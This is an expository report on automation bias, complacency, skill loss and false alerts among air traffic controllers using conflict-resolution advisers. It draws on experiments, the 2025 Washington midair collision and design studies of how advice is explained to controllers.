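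An early experiment shows how workload affects people's monitoring of automation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had participants steer and manage fuel by hand in a simplified flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The participants missed many of the automation's failures, but they caught nearly all of them when watching the engine was their only task. They also did worse when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied during the session, so people seem to monitor automation less closely when its reliability is constant.

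How much effort a check takes depends on the traffic. *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) describes how controllers at Maastricht look for conflicts, based on earlier research and on watching two controllers for two hours each. A controller first compares the levels of two aircraft, then their directions, and considers speed only if both leave doubt. Speeds take more effort to compare than levels or headings. Tracks that converge at a shallow angle are harder to judge than tracks that cross at right angles. Climbing and descending aircraft are harder still, because their speed over the ground changes with height and they pass through the levels of more traffic.

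A controller who checks an advisory has to do much the same work as the system that produced it, predicting the aircraft's new path and comparing it with the path of every aircraft nearby. Checking is therefore hardest when an aircraft is climbing, which is also when the system's prediction is least reliable.

Suppose that checking an advisory takes 15 seconds. At 10 advisories an hour, checking all of them takes two and a half minutes an hour. If one advisory in 1,000 is unsafe, the controller meets one every 100 hours and spends more than four hours on checks for each one found. Avoiding a loss of separation is well worth four hours, but the controller decides on one check at a time. Each time, the controller must choose whether to spend 15 seconds on a check that will almost certainly find nothing or on another task that plainly needs doing.

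Calling a controller complacent requires knowing how much checking the tool's reliability warrants, and nobody can know that for a new tool whose failure rate is unknown. If a tool gave unsafe advice once in ten million cases, skipping most checks would be sensible. After an accident, people are tempted to call any skipped check complacent, because the one that mattered is now obvious.

### Omission and commission

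Over-reliance leads to two types of error. In an **error of omission**, the operator fails to act because the tool gave no prompt. This would happen in the earlier case, where nobody entered the climb limit in the system, if the controller waited for an advisory. In an **error of commission**, the operator acts on wrong advice, for example by turning a jet into the path of a third aircraft.

Showing the reason for an advisory may help a controller reject a bad turn, but it doesn't help with a conflict that has no advisory, so the two errors need different defences. Under the example adviser's definition, controllers must not treat a missing advisory as a sign that there is no conflict, but Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that neither instructions nor training can prevent automation bias. A safety case should therefore not count this rule as a barrier until a trial has shown that controllers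 keep looking for conflicts themselves.

Controllers can make errors of commission even when they check the advice. A controller can look at the third aircraft without taking in its level, because they already have an answer from the advisory and are looking only to confirm it. Eye-movement recordings would still show that the controller looked in the right place.

A second controller is a weaker check than an independent one would be, because both controllers see the same advisory on the same display and each may assume that the other has checked it. If two controllers each accepted 30 per cent of unsafe advisories and judged them independently, they would both accept the same one only 9 per cent of the time. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, so the figure for a pair probably lies between 9 and 30 per cent.

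### Why practice and expertise do not remove the effect

According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome complacency. Experienced controllers are much better at seeing that a turn is bad, but this skill helps only once they look at the turn, and expertise does not give them more attention for doing so.

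Practice can even make over-reliance worse, because almost all the evidence a controller gets from practising with a good tool is that the tool is right. In 40 hours with the example adviser, a controller receives about 400 advisories. The probability that none is unsafe is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 67 per cent. Two controllers in three would therefore finish this period without seeing a dangerous error, and any checks they skipped would have caused no harm. Training that includes deliberate failures gives controllers experience of such errors, which may reduce the bias even if it cannot prevent it.

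A recent experiment with doctors suggests that knowing about AI's weaknesses is not enough to prevent over-reliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included judging its output critically. Each physician worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. For one randomly chosen group, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for the group whose advice had no errors.

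The experiment had no group without advice, so part of the gap may come from losing correct advice on three cases rather than from being misled. Written cases also lack the time pressure of a radar position. No similar figures appear to exist yet for controllers using an AI conflict adviser, so the older experiments with conventional aids remain the best guide for them.

### Experiments with aids that fail

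The most direct test with controllers dates from 2005. In two experiments, experienced, fully qualified controllers worked simulated traffic under Free Flight, a concept in which pilots share decisions about separation with controllers. They had an aid for dealing with conflicts between aircraft. In the first experiment, the aid was reliable and improved the controllers' performance while reducing their mental workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

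The second result shows an error of omission by controllers, the people the safety case is about, so it is more valuable than many results from students. However, it is based on the detection of only one conflict. Free Flight may also exaggerate the effect, because controllers who mainly monitor miss what they would learn about each flight by giving it clearances.

Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2016) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Benefits of imperfect conflict resolution advisory aids for future air traffic control*. Their 24 participants handled either medium or heavy traffic, and each worked without an aid, with a reliable aid and with two unreliable versions. Errors by one unreliable version led to a second conflict sooner than errors by the other. The aid improved performance and reduced workload compared with manual control, even when it was unreliable, and it did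 not reduce participants' awareness of the traffic. Participants trusted the unreliable versions less than the reliable one but depended on them just as much.

The 2005 and 2016 results are compatible, because an aid can help on average and still do harm when it fails. Suppose that a controller working alone resolves 95 per cent of conflicts well. With the adviser, this rises to 99 per cent when the advice is right but falls to 60 per cent when it is wrong. If the advice is right for 97 conflicts in 100, the overall share is

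0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.60 = 97.8 per cent

This is better than the controller does alone, although in the three conflicts where the advice is wrong, the controller does far worse than without the tool. On average, the tool helps only if its advice is right in at least about 90 per cent of conflicts. Even above that point, the average may hide a serious problem, because it gives a clumsy turn that wastes fuel the same weight as a turn that causes a loss of separation. It is also calculated as if wrong advice were no more common in difficult traffic than in easy traffic.

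The effect of wrong advice also depends on the form of the aid. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task*, compared an aid that only presented relevant information with three that helped to make the decision. Participants matched military units to targets, using aids that were right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent, wrong output from the decision aids reduced accuracy more than wrong output from the information aid. At 60 per cent, both kinds of aid harmed performance when they were wrong. A likely explanation is that people with the information aid still had to compare the options, which gave them a chance to notice errors, while people with a decision aid could skip that comparison once the aid was right often enough to be worth following.

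*Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) looked for the same pattern across 18 experiments. More automation generally improved routine performance, but it worsened performance when the automation failed and reduced people's awareness of the situation. The harm was most likely when a design went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action. A conflict probe does the first and a conflict adviser does the second. EASA divides Levels 1A and 1B at roughly the same place. Good results with a probe are therefore weak evidence of how the same controllers would perform with an adviser.

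Some researchers doubt that this trade-off exists in real control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The absence of degree of automation trade-offs in complex work settings*, studied professional nuclear operators in realistic simulators and did not find it. A full control room has alarms, colleagues and procedures that a laboratory task lacks, and these may catch errors that a lone participant would miss. Professionals also differ a good deal from one another, which makes a real effect harder to detect. The meta-analysis is a strong reason to test whether any new adviser causes harm when it fails, but it does not show how large the harm will be in a particular centre.

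### The first failure

People often handle the first failure of an automated system worse than later ones. Until then, they have only seen the system succeed, so they are not looking for an error, may take time to believe one, and do not yet know what a failure looks like. The 2005 result with the inaccurate aid fits this pattern.

The evidence for a distinct first-failure effect is weaker than common use of the term suggests. Each participant has only one first failure, so if 4 of 12 controllers miss it, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 10 to 65 per cent. Researchers also tend to place the failure late in a session so that trust can build first, and by then participants may be tired. If every later failure is of the same type, participants may catch those failures only because they have learned to recognise that type. A controller who has seen the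 adviser overestimate a climb isn't necessarily prepared for an advisory that ignores a danger area.

The effect still matters for the example adviser, because most first failures will happen in service. On average, a controller works 100 hours at the sector before seeing an unsafe advisory, which is longer than a trial is likely to last. A centre that gives the tool to 100 controllers will eventually have about 100 first failures, spread over months. A colleague's report of an error may make the others more careful, but not as much as experiencing one themselves.

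Controllers' trust may also fall further after the first failure than the tool's performance justifies. In the experiment by Trapsilawati and colleagues, trust fell but participants kept using the aid as before. Asking controllers how much they trust a tool is therefore a poor substitute for observing what they do with its advice.

### Loss of manual skill

An adviser can also weaken controllers' ability to work without it. A controller who spends years accepting or rejecting its suggestions gets less practice at coming up with solutions. This matters when the red banner appears with 18 aircraft in the sector and the controller has to manage them without the adviser.

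de Rooij and colleagues name this as a risk of giving controllers a supervisory role, but did not measure it. They propose that a computer should take full control of some simple flights while the controller continues to work the rest by hand. In their earlier simulation, six controllers could hand individual flights to the computer and take them back. The controllers accepted the arrangement, but they seemed to pay less attention to the flights they had handed over, as if these had dropped out of their mental picture of the traffic. This becomes a problem when one of those flights conflicts with one that the controller is still working. The design may preserve skill, but at some cost in awareness.

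Direct evidence on skill comes from other professions. In *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. This is a reason for concern about controllers, because resolving a conflict is almost entirely mental work. However, the researchers tested the pilots at only one point in their careers, so they could not measure how much skill each had lost.

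Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres before and after they introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. They looked only at examinations that experienced doctors did without the tool. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the tool was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards.

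This was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods. The doctors may also have kept their skill but come to rely on prompts, and so searched less carefully when none were available. The difference hardly matters to the person in front of the red banner, but retraining would probably help more with lost skill than with a habit of waiting for prompts.

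Skill loss can also make an adviser look better than it is. Suppose controllers mishandle 5 conflicts in 10,000 before the example adviser arrives. With 10 conflicts an hour, that is 0.005 unsafe clearances an hour. After some years with the tool, their unaided error rate has doubled to 10 in 10,000, or 0.01 unsafe clearances an hour. The adviser averts half of these and causes 0.003 an hour of its own, for a total of 0.008. If the developer switched the tool off for a week, they would measure 0.01 without it and 0.008 with it, and the adviser would seem to improve safety, even though the rate was only 0.005 before it was installed. The developer needs a baseline from before the tool's introduction, because nobody can measure it afterwards.

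### Rejecting correct advice

Controllers also reject good advice. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn) followed up a project in which advisories that matched a controller's own way of solving a conflict had improved acceptance. Even so, controllers sometimes rejected their own earlier solutions when they mistakenly believed that these came from automation.

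Controllers may have rejected these solutions because they hold automation to a stricter standard than themselves. Or they may solve the same traffic differently at different times, and would have rejected some of these solutions from any source. Either way, copying a controller's style cannot bring acceptance to 100 per cent, and a low acceptance rate does not prove that the advice was bad.

Rejecting advice can be reasonable. The controller may know about a danger area that the tool's map does not yet show, or may have an equally good solution. Under-reliance is harmful when the controller rejects correct advice and then does something worse, or does nothing.

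The harm from ignoring advice depends on which advice controllers reject. In the earlier estimate for controllers who mishandle one conflict in 1,000, the adviser prevented 0.005 unsafe clearances an hour and caused 0.003, a net gain of 0.002. If controllers come to ignore half of all advisories at random, both figures halve and the gain falls to 0.001. If they ignore half of the advice that would have averted an error, but still accept as many unsafe advisories as before, the adviser prevents 0.0025 unsafe clearances an hour and causes 0.003, a net increase of 0.0005.

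Controllers could easily reject good advice and accept bad advice. Advice is most useful when the controller has misread the traffic, but the same misreading makes correct advice look wrong and makes unsafe advice that fits it look right. A trial therefore has to measure how well controllers tell good advice from bad, since the overall acceptance rate could be the same whether they accept mostly good advice or mostly bad.

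### The arithmetic of false alerts

Controllers can reasonably distrust warnings when most of them are false, and even a good detector gives mostly false warnings when the events it detects are rare. For example, 10 of 1,000 pairs of aircraft might be in true conflict. A detector that finds 95 per cent of the true conflicts and gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of the other pairs would produce 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 correct alerts and 0.05 × 990 = 49.5 false ones. Only 16 per cent of the 59 alerts would be real, so a controller who doubted any single alert would be right about five times out of six.

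In general, if p is the share of pairs in conflict, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are real = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

| Detector and traffic | Alerts per 1,000 pairs | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10 true conflicts, 95% hits, 5% false alarms | 59 | 16% |
| The same, but 99% hits | 59 | 17% |
| The same, but 1% false alarms | 19 | 49% |
| 100 true conflicts, 95% hits, 5% false alarms | 140 | 68% |

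Reducing false alarms greatly raises the share of alerts that are real, but finding more of the true conflicts hardly changes it. The last row shows why a developer should not quote this share from a test with unusually many conflicts. A simulation that packs a day's conflicts into an hour will make the alerts look far more trustworthy than they will be in service.

Designers have good reason to accept many false alerts. If missing a conflict is 100 times as bad as giving a false alert, expected harm is lowest when the detector alerts whenever the probability of a conflict exceeds 1 in 101, even though many of those alerts will be false. But this threshold is too low if each false alert also makes the controller slower to respond to the next alert, because the calculation holds the harm of a false alert fixed.

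The best evidence from real air traffic control is against the "cry wolf" effect, in which frequent false alerts lead controllers to ignore true ones or respond to them late. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, analysed aircraft tracks and controllers' actions around 495 conflict alerts at American en-route centres. About 45 per cent of the alerts were false, ranging from 28 to 58 per cent between centres. Centres with more false alerts also had more alerts that nobody responded to, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers there ignored more of the true alerts or responded to them later. Often the controllers had already changed an aircraft's path before the alert came.

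This suggests that the controllers were judging the traffic for themselves and using the alert as a backstop. That is reassuring about conflict alert, but less so about a conflict adviser, which acts minutes earlier and takes over some of the thinking that allowed those controllers to tell which alerts to ignore. More than half of their alerts were also real, compared with 16 per cent in the example. The controllers relied more on the system when a conflict was hard to visualise, which is also when checking an adviser's output takes the most effort.

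### The conflict alert before the Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet flying as American Airlines flight 5342 collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. A conflict alert, which was conventional software with no AI, had worked as designed but did not prevent the collision.

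*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Soper, 2026), a presentation to the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that the tower controller's conflict alert first activated 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart on converging courses. With the conflict alert active, the controller should have issued a safety alert but did not. A safety alert gives the crews updated information about the other aircraft and, if feasible, another course to fly. Soper concluded that a timely safety alert might have allowed one or both crews to avoid the collision.

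An alert that comes 26 seconds ahead leaves little time to act. In the simulations by Chen and colleagues, a controller's decision and a full radio exchange took about 20 seconds, which would leave about six for the aircraft to move apart. An urgent warning can be shorter than a routine clearance, and pilots can act before they finish repeating it, but the alert still works only if the controller believes it at once.

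The design of the alert did not encourage that. Wilson (2026), in a second presentation on the collision, noted that the alert looked and sounded the same however severe the conflict was. Activations were common at the airport, and the investigators considered desensitisation "a concern", which is weaker than finding that the controller ignored the alert because of earlier false ones. This concern does not contradict Wickens and colleagues, who studied en-route centres, where aircraft are normally much further apart than they are near an airport.

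The controller had another reason not to react. The helicopter's crew was responsible for seeing the jet and staying clear of it, a procedure called visual separation. According to Wilson, the controller expected this to work because it had worked repeatedly, and that expectation made a deviation harder to notice, especially under high workload. The same controller was handling helicopters as well as the airport's other local traffic, had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes earlier, and saw traffic increase again about 90 seconds before the collision. Complacency towards automation develops under similar conditions, when a system has a long record of success and other tasks compete for attention, although here the controller relied on a procedure instead of a machine.

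The alert was a small part of the NTSB's explanation, and a better one would not have changed where the helicopter route ran. The NTSB's report, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, gives the probable cause as the FAA's placement of that route close to a runway approach, its failure to review such routes and act on warnings, and the air traffic system's over-reliance on visual separation. It also lists the tower team's workload and loss of situation awareness among the causes.

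In a February 2026 letter, the NTSB recommended that the FAA provide "more salient and meaningful alerts to controllers" according to the severity of the conflict, and then train controllers to use them. Whether this improves safety depends on how well the alerts are graded. Suppose the detector above classes 13 of its 59 alerts as "severe" and 8 of those are real. A severe alert is then real 62 per cent of the time, and controllers have good reason to act on it immediately. But the other 46 alerts include only 1.5 real conflicts on average, or about 3 per cent, so controllers may reasonably stop paying attention to them.

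The House of Representatives took up the recommendation in the ALERT Act. Section 116 of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7613* (2026) would have the FAA convene a task force on the controllers' conflict alert, with voting members from the controllers' union and experts on how people respond to alerts. The task force would have to consider false and nuisance alerts, training, and whether to combine several systems on one display. The deadlines are generous, allowing up to four years and three months in total, or six months more if the task force gets an extension. The FAA would have three months to convene the task force, which would work for a year and then have four months to report. The FAA would then have eight months to write a plan and up to two years to carry it out.

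Funk's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026) reports that the House and Senate passed competing bills. On 7 December 2026 negotiators reached a final agreement under the name of the Senate's bill, the ROTOR Act. Congress had not yet voted on it when ABC News published *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) the same day. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) emphasises reviews of helicopter routes and equipment that shows pilots nearby aircraft. Such equipment would warn the crew directly, without a controller having to notice an alert and pass it on. The NTSB estimates that the first spoken warning would have come 59 seconds before the collision, 33 seconds earlier than the alert in the tower.

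## Designing advice that a controller can judge

The way a tool presents advice affects how often controllers accept bad advice and reject good advice. A recommended 20-degree turn can appear as a bare number, as a line on the radar picture with the predicted miss distance beside it, or as one of three options with reasons. It can appear before or after the controller has thought about the conflict. Designers should choose the presentation that best helps controllers check the advice, but most experiments have measured whether controllers accept it.

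### One suggestion or several, and when to show them

A single advisory is quick to read. If checking one takes 15 seconds, checking three takes 45, and in 45 seconds two jets flying head-on, each at 450 knots, get 11 NM closer. However, a controller can accept a single option without comparing it with anything, while a list at least requires a choice. Having to choose is less of a safeguard than it seems, because the options usually come from the same prediction. If the tool has overestimated a jet's rate of climb, all three may be wrong.

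According to Westin's doctoral thesis at TU Delft, *Strategic Conformance* (2017), EUROCONTROL planned for CORA, its adviser of the early 2000s, to give controllers a ranked list of advisories. A display can instead show every safe heading and let the controller choose. The Solution Space Diagram, a research display from Delft, draws a ring around an aircraft and colours the headings that lead to a conflict. Several controllers told Westin that it made speed changes easier to use, but also that they felt "driven" by it and assessed conflicts less thoroughly when busy. None of the experiments below compared a single advisory with a ranked list, so the choice between those two is still based on argument rather than experimental evidence.

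*Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) recommends giving advice before the controller has decided what to do. This saves time and avoids a conflict between the controller's decision and the tool's advice. However, a controller who sees the tool's answer first may never work out another one to compare it with.

In the reverse order, the controller forms a plan and the tool checks it. Suppose the controller's plan is unsafe in one conflict in 1,000, and the tool misses one unsafe plan in 1,000. If these errors are unrelated and the controller heeds every correct objection, one unsafe clearance gets through in a million conflicts. Now suppose the tool advises first, one advisory in 1,000 is unsafe, and controllers accept 30 per cent of the unsafe ones. Then 300 unsafe clearances get through in a million conflicts. The real advantage of checking is smaller,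 because the same climbing aircraft can mislead both the controller and the tool. Checking a plan also does not help a controller who has not noticed the conflict. One compromise, apparently untested, is for the tool to mark the conflict at once but withhold its advisory until the controller asks for it or only six minutes remain.

### Replaying controllers' own solutions

The European project MUFASA set out to study the effect of conformance, the match between an advisory and the controller's own solution. The project needed a tool that solved conflicts exactly as a particular controller would, but nobody knew how to build one. Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst instead recorded controllers' solutions and later presented them as advice from a machine.

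Sixteen participants from the Shannon centre in Ireland, most of them en-route controllers, first worked two-minute scenarios by hand at four times normal speed. All the aircraft flew at one level, so participants could separate them only by changing headings or speeds. The researchers made 16 scenarios from four basic ones by rotating the traffic and renaming the entry and exit points, so that participants would not recognise the repeated conflicts. About three weeks after the first session, the participants worked the traffic again with an "automation advisory". Half of the advisories replayed the participant's own solution, and the other half a colleague's different but workable one.

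Participants accepted 75.0 per cent of their own solutions and 56.6 per cent of their colleagues'. On average, they took 4.9 seconds to respond to their own and 5.9 seconds to respond to their colleagues'. As Westin points out, they rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own work, and they reported afterwards that they had not recognised any of these replays.

Traffic complexity affected acceptance almost as much as conformance did. Participants accepted 74.6 per cent of advisories in complex traffic and 57.0 per cent in simple traffic, and Westin suspects that under time pressure they did not fully evaluate the advice. This did no harm in the experiment because every advisory solved the conflict, as the researchers had told participants it would, though perhaps not in the best way. Participants therefore had little safety reason to check the advisories, so the acceptance rates mainly show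 which safe solutions they liked.

### Why controllers rejected their own work

In the follow-up study, Westin and colleagues tested three possible reasons with 14 Swedish participants, five of them experienced controllers and nine trainees.

Controllers may not solve the same conflict the same way each time. Each participant solved the same right-angle conflict four times, and how consistent they were depended on what counted as the same solution. The aircraft they moved always passed behind the other one for seven participants and always in front for four, but only three participants always picked the same aircraft and turned it right. A replayed solution can therefore match a controller's general approach but differ in the details. MUFASA had compared solutions by aircraft, type of clearance and direction, so some of the "own" solutions may not have been typical of that controller.

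Controllers may also be biased against machines. The five experienced controllers received advice that the researchers attributed either to another controller or to automation. They accepted 19 of 20 advisories, too many for acceptance rates to reveal a difference between the two sources. In a questionnaire, they rated the supposedly human advice as slightly safer, although the solutions were the same. Two participants reported accepting advisories they did not agree with. For a safety case, this is the most useful result of the three tests, because it shows that a 95 per cent acceptance rate can hide disagreement.

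The third possibility was that the display had not given controllers enough information to understand the advice. The trainees tried two versions of the Solution Space Diagram and found the fuller one easier to understand, but it made no difference to how many advisories they accepted. They accepted 78 per cent of advisories in their own style and 67 per cent of the others, a gap that was not statistically significant with only nine people.

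Inconsistency seems the likeliest explanation for the rejections in MUFASA, though a sample this small cannot exclude the others.

### MAHALO: three kinds of advice and three displays

MAHALO, a later project in the SESAR programme, used models instead of replays and also varied the amount of explanation. Westin, Borst and colleagues report in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* that 34 controllers took part and that the analysis covered 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The project's guidelines give a total of 36, which is probably the number who supplied training data, since the full set of 1,296 solutions equals 36 controllers times 36 conflicts.

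In the first session, each controller solved six scenarios six times by hand. The team then produced three kinds of advice.

| Advice | How the team produced it |
|---|---|
| Personal | They built a model for each controller from consistent patterns in that person's solutions. They had intended to train a neural network for each, but had too little data. |
| Group | A neural network learned from images of the Solution Space Diagram to predict which aircraft controllers would turn, and by how much. It had 720 solutions to learn from for the Italian trial and 1,296 for the Swedish one. |
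| Optimised | A reinforcement learning program ignored the controllers' solutions. It adjusted the separation distance and look-ahead time of an existing algorithm, in which aircraft repel each other like equal electric charges, to avoid losses of separation and keep detours short. |

Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an automated agent that did the routine work and suggested a heading for each conflict. The simplest display showed only a line for the new heading. The second added the Solution Space Diagram, and the third added text giving the reason for the advisory and its target separation. Each controller saw all nine combinations of advice and display in two scenarios, for a total of 18 runs.

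The type of advice affected how much controllers agreed with it, but not in a consistent direction. Controllers agreed most with the optimised advice in one Italian scenario and least with it in one Swedish scenario. The optimised advice had target separations of 6.6 and 7.7 NM in Italy and about 10.5 NM in Sweden. It also appeared about 20 seconds into the Italian scenarios but more than a minute and a half into the Swedish ones, so separation distance is not the only possible explanation for the difference in agreement.

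The team divided the controllers in each scenario into two halves, according to how close their usual separation was to that of the optimised advice. The closer half generally responded more favourably. In one Italian scenario with the fullest display, the median change to the advised separation was zero in the closer half and 2.6 NM in the other. Many of the comparisons were not significant, and in one the less closely matched half agreed more with the advice. Still, separation is a sensible setting to personalise, within limits. The example adviser must keep aircraft at least 8 NM apart, so it could offer 10 NM to a controller who prefers that, but not 6 NM to one who prefers less.

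Averaged over the three kinds of advice, displaying more information did not make controllers significantly more favourable. But in one Italian scenario, more information raised agreement with group advice and lowered agreement with personal and optimised advice. Westin and colleagues suggest that displaying the target separation makes it easier for controllers to notice that they would have chosen a different one.

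That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Of the 16 tests for such an interaction (four measures in each of four scenarios), only one was significant, with a p-value of 0.011. If no interaction existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result that strong would be 1 − 0.989¹⁶, or about 16 per cent.

Westin and colleagues also question whether the aim should be to make controllers accept more advice. Better understanding should lead controllers to reject advice that does not suit the situation, so an explanation can work well and still reduce acceptance. A display that increased acceptance of both good and bad advice would be hazardous.

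### ARTIMATION: how much explanation

The SESAR project ARTIMATION compared three ways of presenting solutions from a genetic algorithm. Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested them on 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students about to leave their training centre (*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*; the paper's abstract reverses these two numbers).

The "black box" display showed the proposed paths, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The heat map added green areas for safe paths the algorithm had explored and red areas for conflicting ones. The storyboard presented the solution as a series of pictures. It also showed a less efficient alternative and what to do if the controller acted late. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the solution for up to a minute, drew the solution they would use themselves and answered questions.

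| Measure | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred display in interviews | Black box, all 11 | Black box 6, heat map 3, storyboard 1 |
| Rated acceptability | Black box significantly above both others | No significant difference between displays |
| Trust and understanding, compared with the other group | Lower | Higher |
| Brain-activity index of approval | Highest for the storyboard, not significant | Highest for the heat map, not significant |

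The experts liked the black box because it was familiar and let them decide quickly. Some participants complained that the heat map hid information on the radar picture. The students who preferred the heat map liked being able to find their own solution. Hurter and colleagues suggest that the brain measurements captured an immediate reaction, before the experts thought about using the display at work. Because the differences were not significant, the questionnaires and interviews deserve more weight.

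"Black box" is a misleading name for a display that shows the planned paths and the smallest distance, because a controller needs those facts to check a solution. The result is better evidence against crowded displays than against explanations. The researchers did not plant errors in the solutions, so the comparison cannot show which display makes a bad solution easiest to spot. Some participants, mainly students, said that a solution different from their own made them doubt theirs, which is useful when the tool is right but dangerous when it is wrong.

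### What to explain, and when

In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight licensed air traffic controllers (ATCOs) from four countries about 11 possible uses for explanations of a tool's advice. All eight wanted explanations for writing reports, and six for learning from the tool or for understanding why it treated two similar conflicts differently. When the advice matched their own view, seven did not need an explanation, and the eighth wanted one only on request. When they disagreed with the advice, half wanted one.

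These are opinions about an imagined tool, and only three of the eight controllers were qualified for area control, the kind of work an en-route adviser would support. Still, the controllers least wanted an explanation when they agreed with the tool, which is a problem because they most need a reason to look again when they and the tool have both missed the same aircraft. Five of the eight also saw no use for an explanation from a tool they already doubted, so explanations may do little to win back trust after an error.

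Controllers can use only as much explanation as they have time to take in. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), which draws on MAHALO and ARTIMATION, recommends greater transparency for tasks without time pressure, such as planning. For live traffic, one of the controllers interviewed by Fennedy and colleagues proposed a "Why?" button that shows a short text or highlights the relevant aircraft on the radar screen.

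Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) have since run a first trial of highlighting aircraft, reported in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*. Controllers watched two of Project Bluebird's agents run a simulated sector and commented aloud. Hawk follows rules, and Falcon optimises the plans of several aircraft together. For a selected aircraft, the display circled the other aircraft that limited what it could safely do. For Falcon, it also drew the planned paths.

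The circles helped controllers find faults. Hawk had marked one aircraft as relevant because it was catching up with another. The controllers saw that the speed difference was only 12 knots and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. In another case, they could not understand why Hawk kept an aircraft on an assigned heading when it could have returned to its own navigation. Falcon's plans gave them more to judge but took more effort to read.

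The controllers' trust in an agent depended on whether it controlled traffic competently, and fell each time they saw it repeat a weakness. Seeing how it worked did not make them trust it. Procter and colleagues describe these findings as preliminary, and the controllers were observing, with no traffic of their own to handle. But this kind of display addresses a specific hazard, because it lets a controller see when the tool has left an aircraft out. For example, an advisory might turn a jet towards a third aircraft that has no circle around it.

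Explanations of a model's internal workings are less useful for this purpose. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a network to steer a single aircraft around a circular no-fly zone. They then calculated a saliency map, which measures how strongly each input affects the network's estimate of future reward:

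saliency of input i = |∂Q_max / ∂s_i|

Here s_i is an input, such as the aircraft's heading, and Q_max is the estimated reward for the best available action. When the aircraft was near the zone, the zone's coordinates had the highest saliency, which Mehmeti and colleagues interpret as attention to safety. But the zone was always in the same place, so the network never had to learn what would happen if the zone moved, and high saliency for its coordinates may mean little. No controllers tested the display. A controller needs to know where a turn leads, but even an accurate saliency map would show only which inputs influenced the turn.

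A good default display for the example adviser would be a line on the radar picture, the predicted smallest distance, and circles around the aircraft included in the calculation. The one-line reason could then be a few keywords, with more detail available on request or after the shift.

### Stated confidence

An adviser could also display how likely its advice is to be safe. This figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 99 in 100 advisories marked "99 per cent" really are safe. Calibration is hard to show for the small error rates that matter. Even with no failures, it takes about 3,000 advisories to establish with 95 per cent confidence that at least 99.9 per cent are safe. At 10 an hour, that is 300 hours of traffic. A controller also has no obvious use for the difference between 99.9 and 99.8 per cent.

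A simple warning on doubtful advice may be more practical, but it can make controllers less careful with unmarked advice. In the earlier case, a tenth of advisories occur in difficult traffic, where 5.5 in 1,000 are unsafe, against 0.5 in 1,000 elsewhere. If the tool marks the difficult ones as doubtful, then out of 10,000 advisories, the 1,000 marked ones contain 5.5 unsafe advisories on average and the other 9,000 contain 4.5. Suppose that without marking, controllers would accept 30 per cent of the unsafe advisories, or three in total. With marking, they check the doubtful advisories carefully and accept only 10 per cent of the unsafe ones, but they relax about the rest and accept 60 per cent of the unsafe ones there. They then accept 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 3.25 unsafe advisories, slightly more than without marking.

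The tool's stated confidence also does not account for facts it lacks, so an advisory to fly through a danger area missing from its map may carry high confidence. Giving a range of outcomes avoids part of the problem because the controller can picture them. With "Passes 9 NM behind, 6 to 12 depending on the wind", the controller knows what to watch and how bad the outcome could be.

MUFASA, MAHALO and ARTIMATION did not test confidence displays. Fennedy and colleagues suggest adapting the level of automation to the AI's confidence, among other factors, but only as a proposal.

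### Does more acceptance mean more safety?

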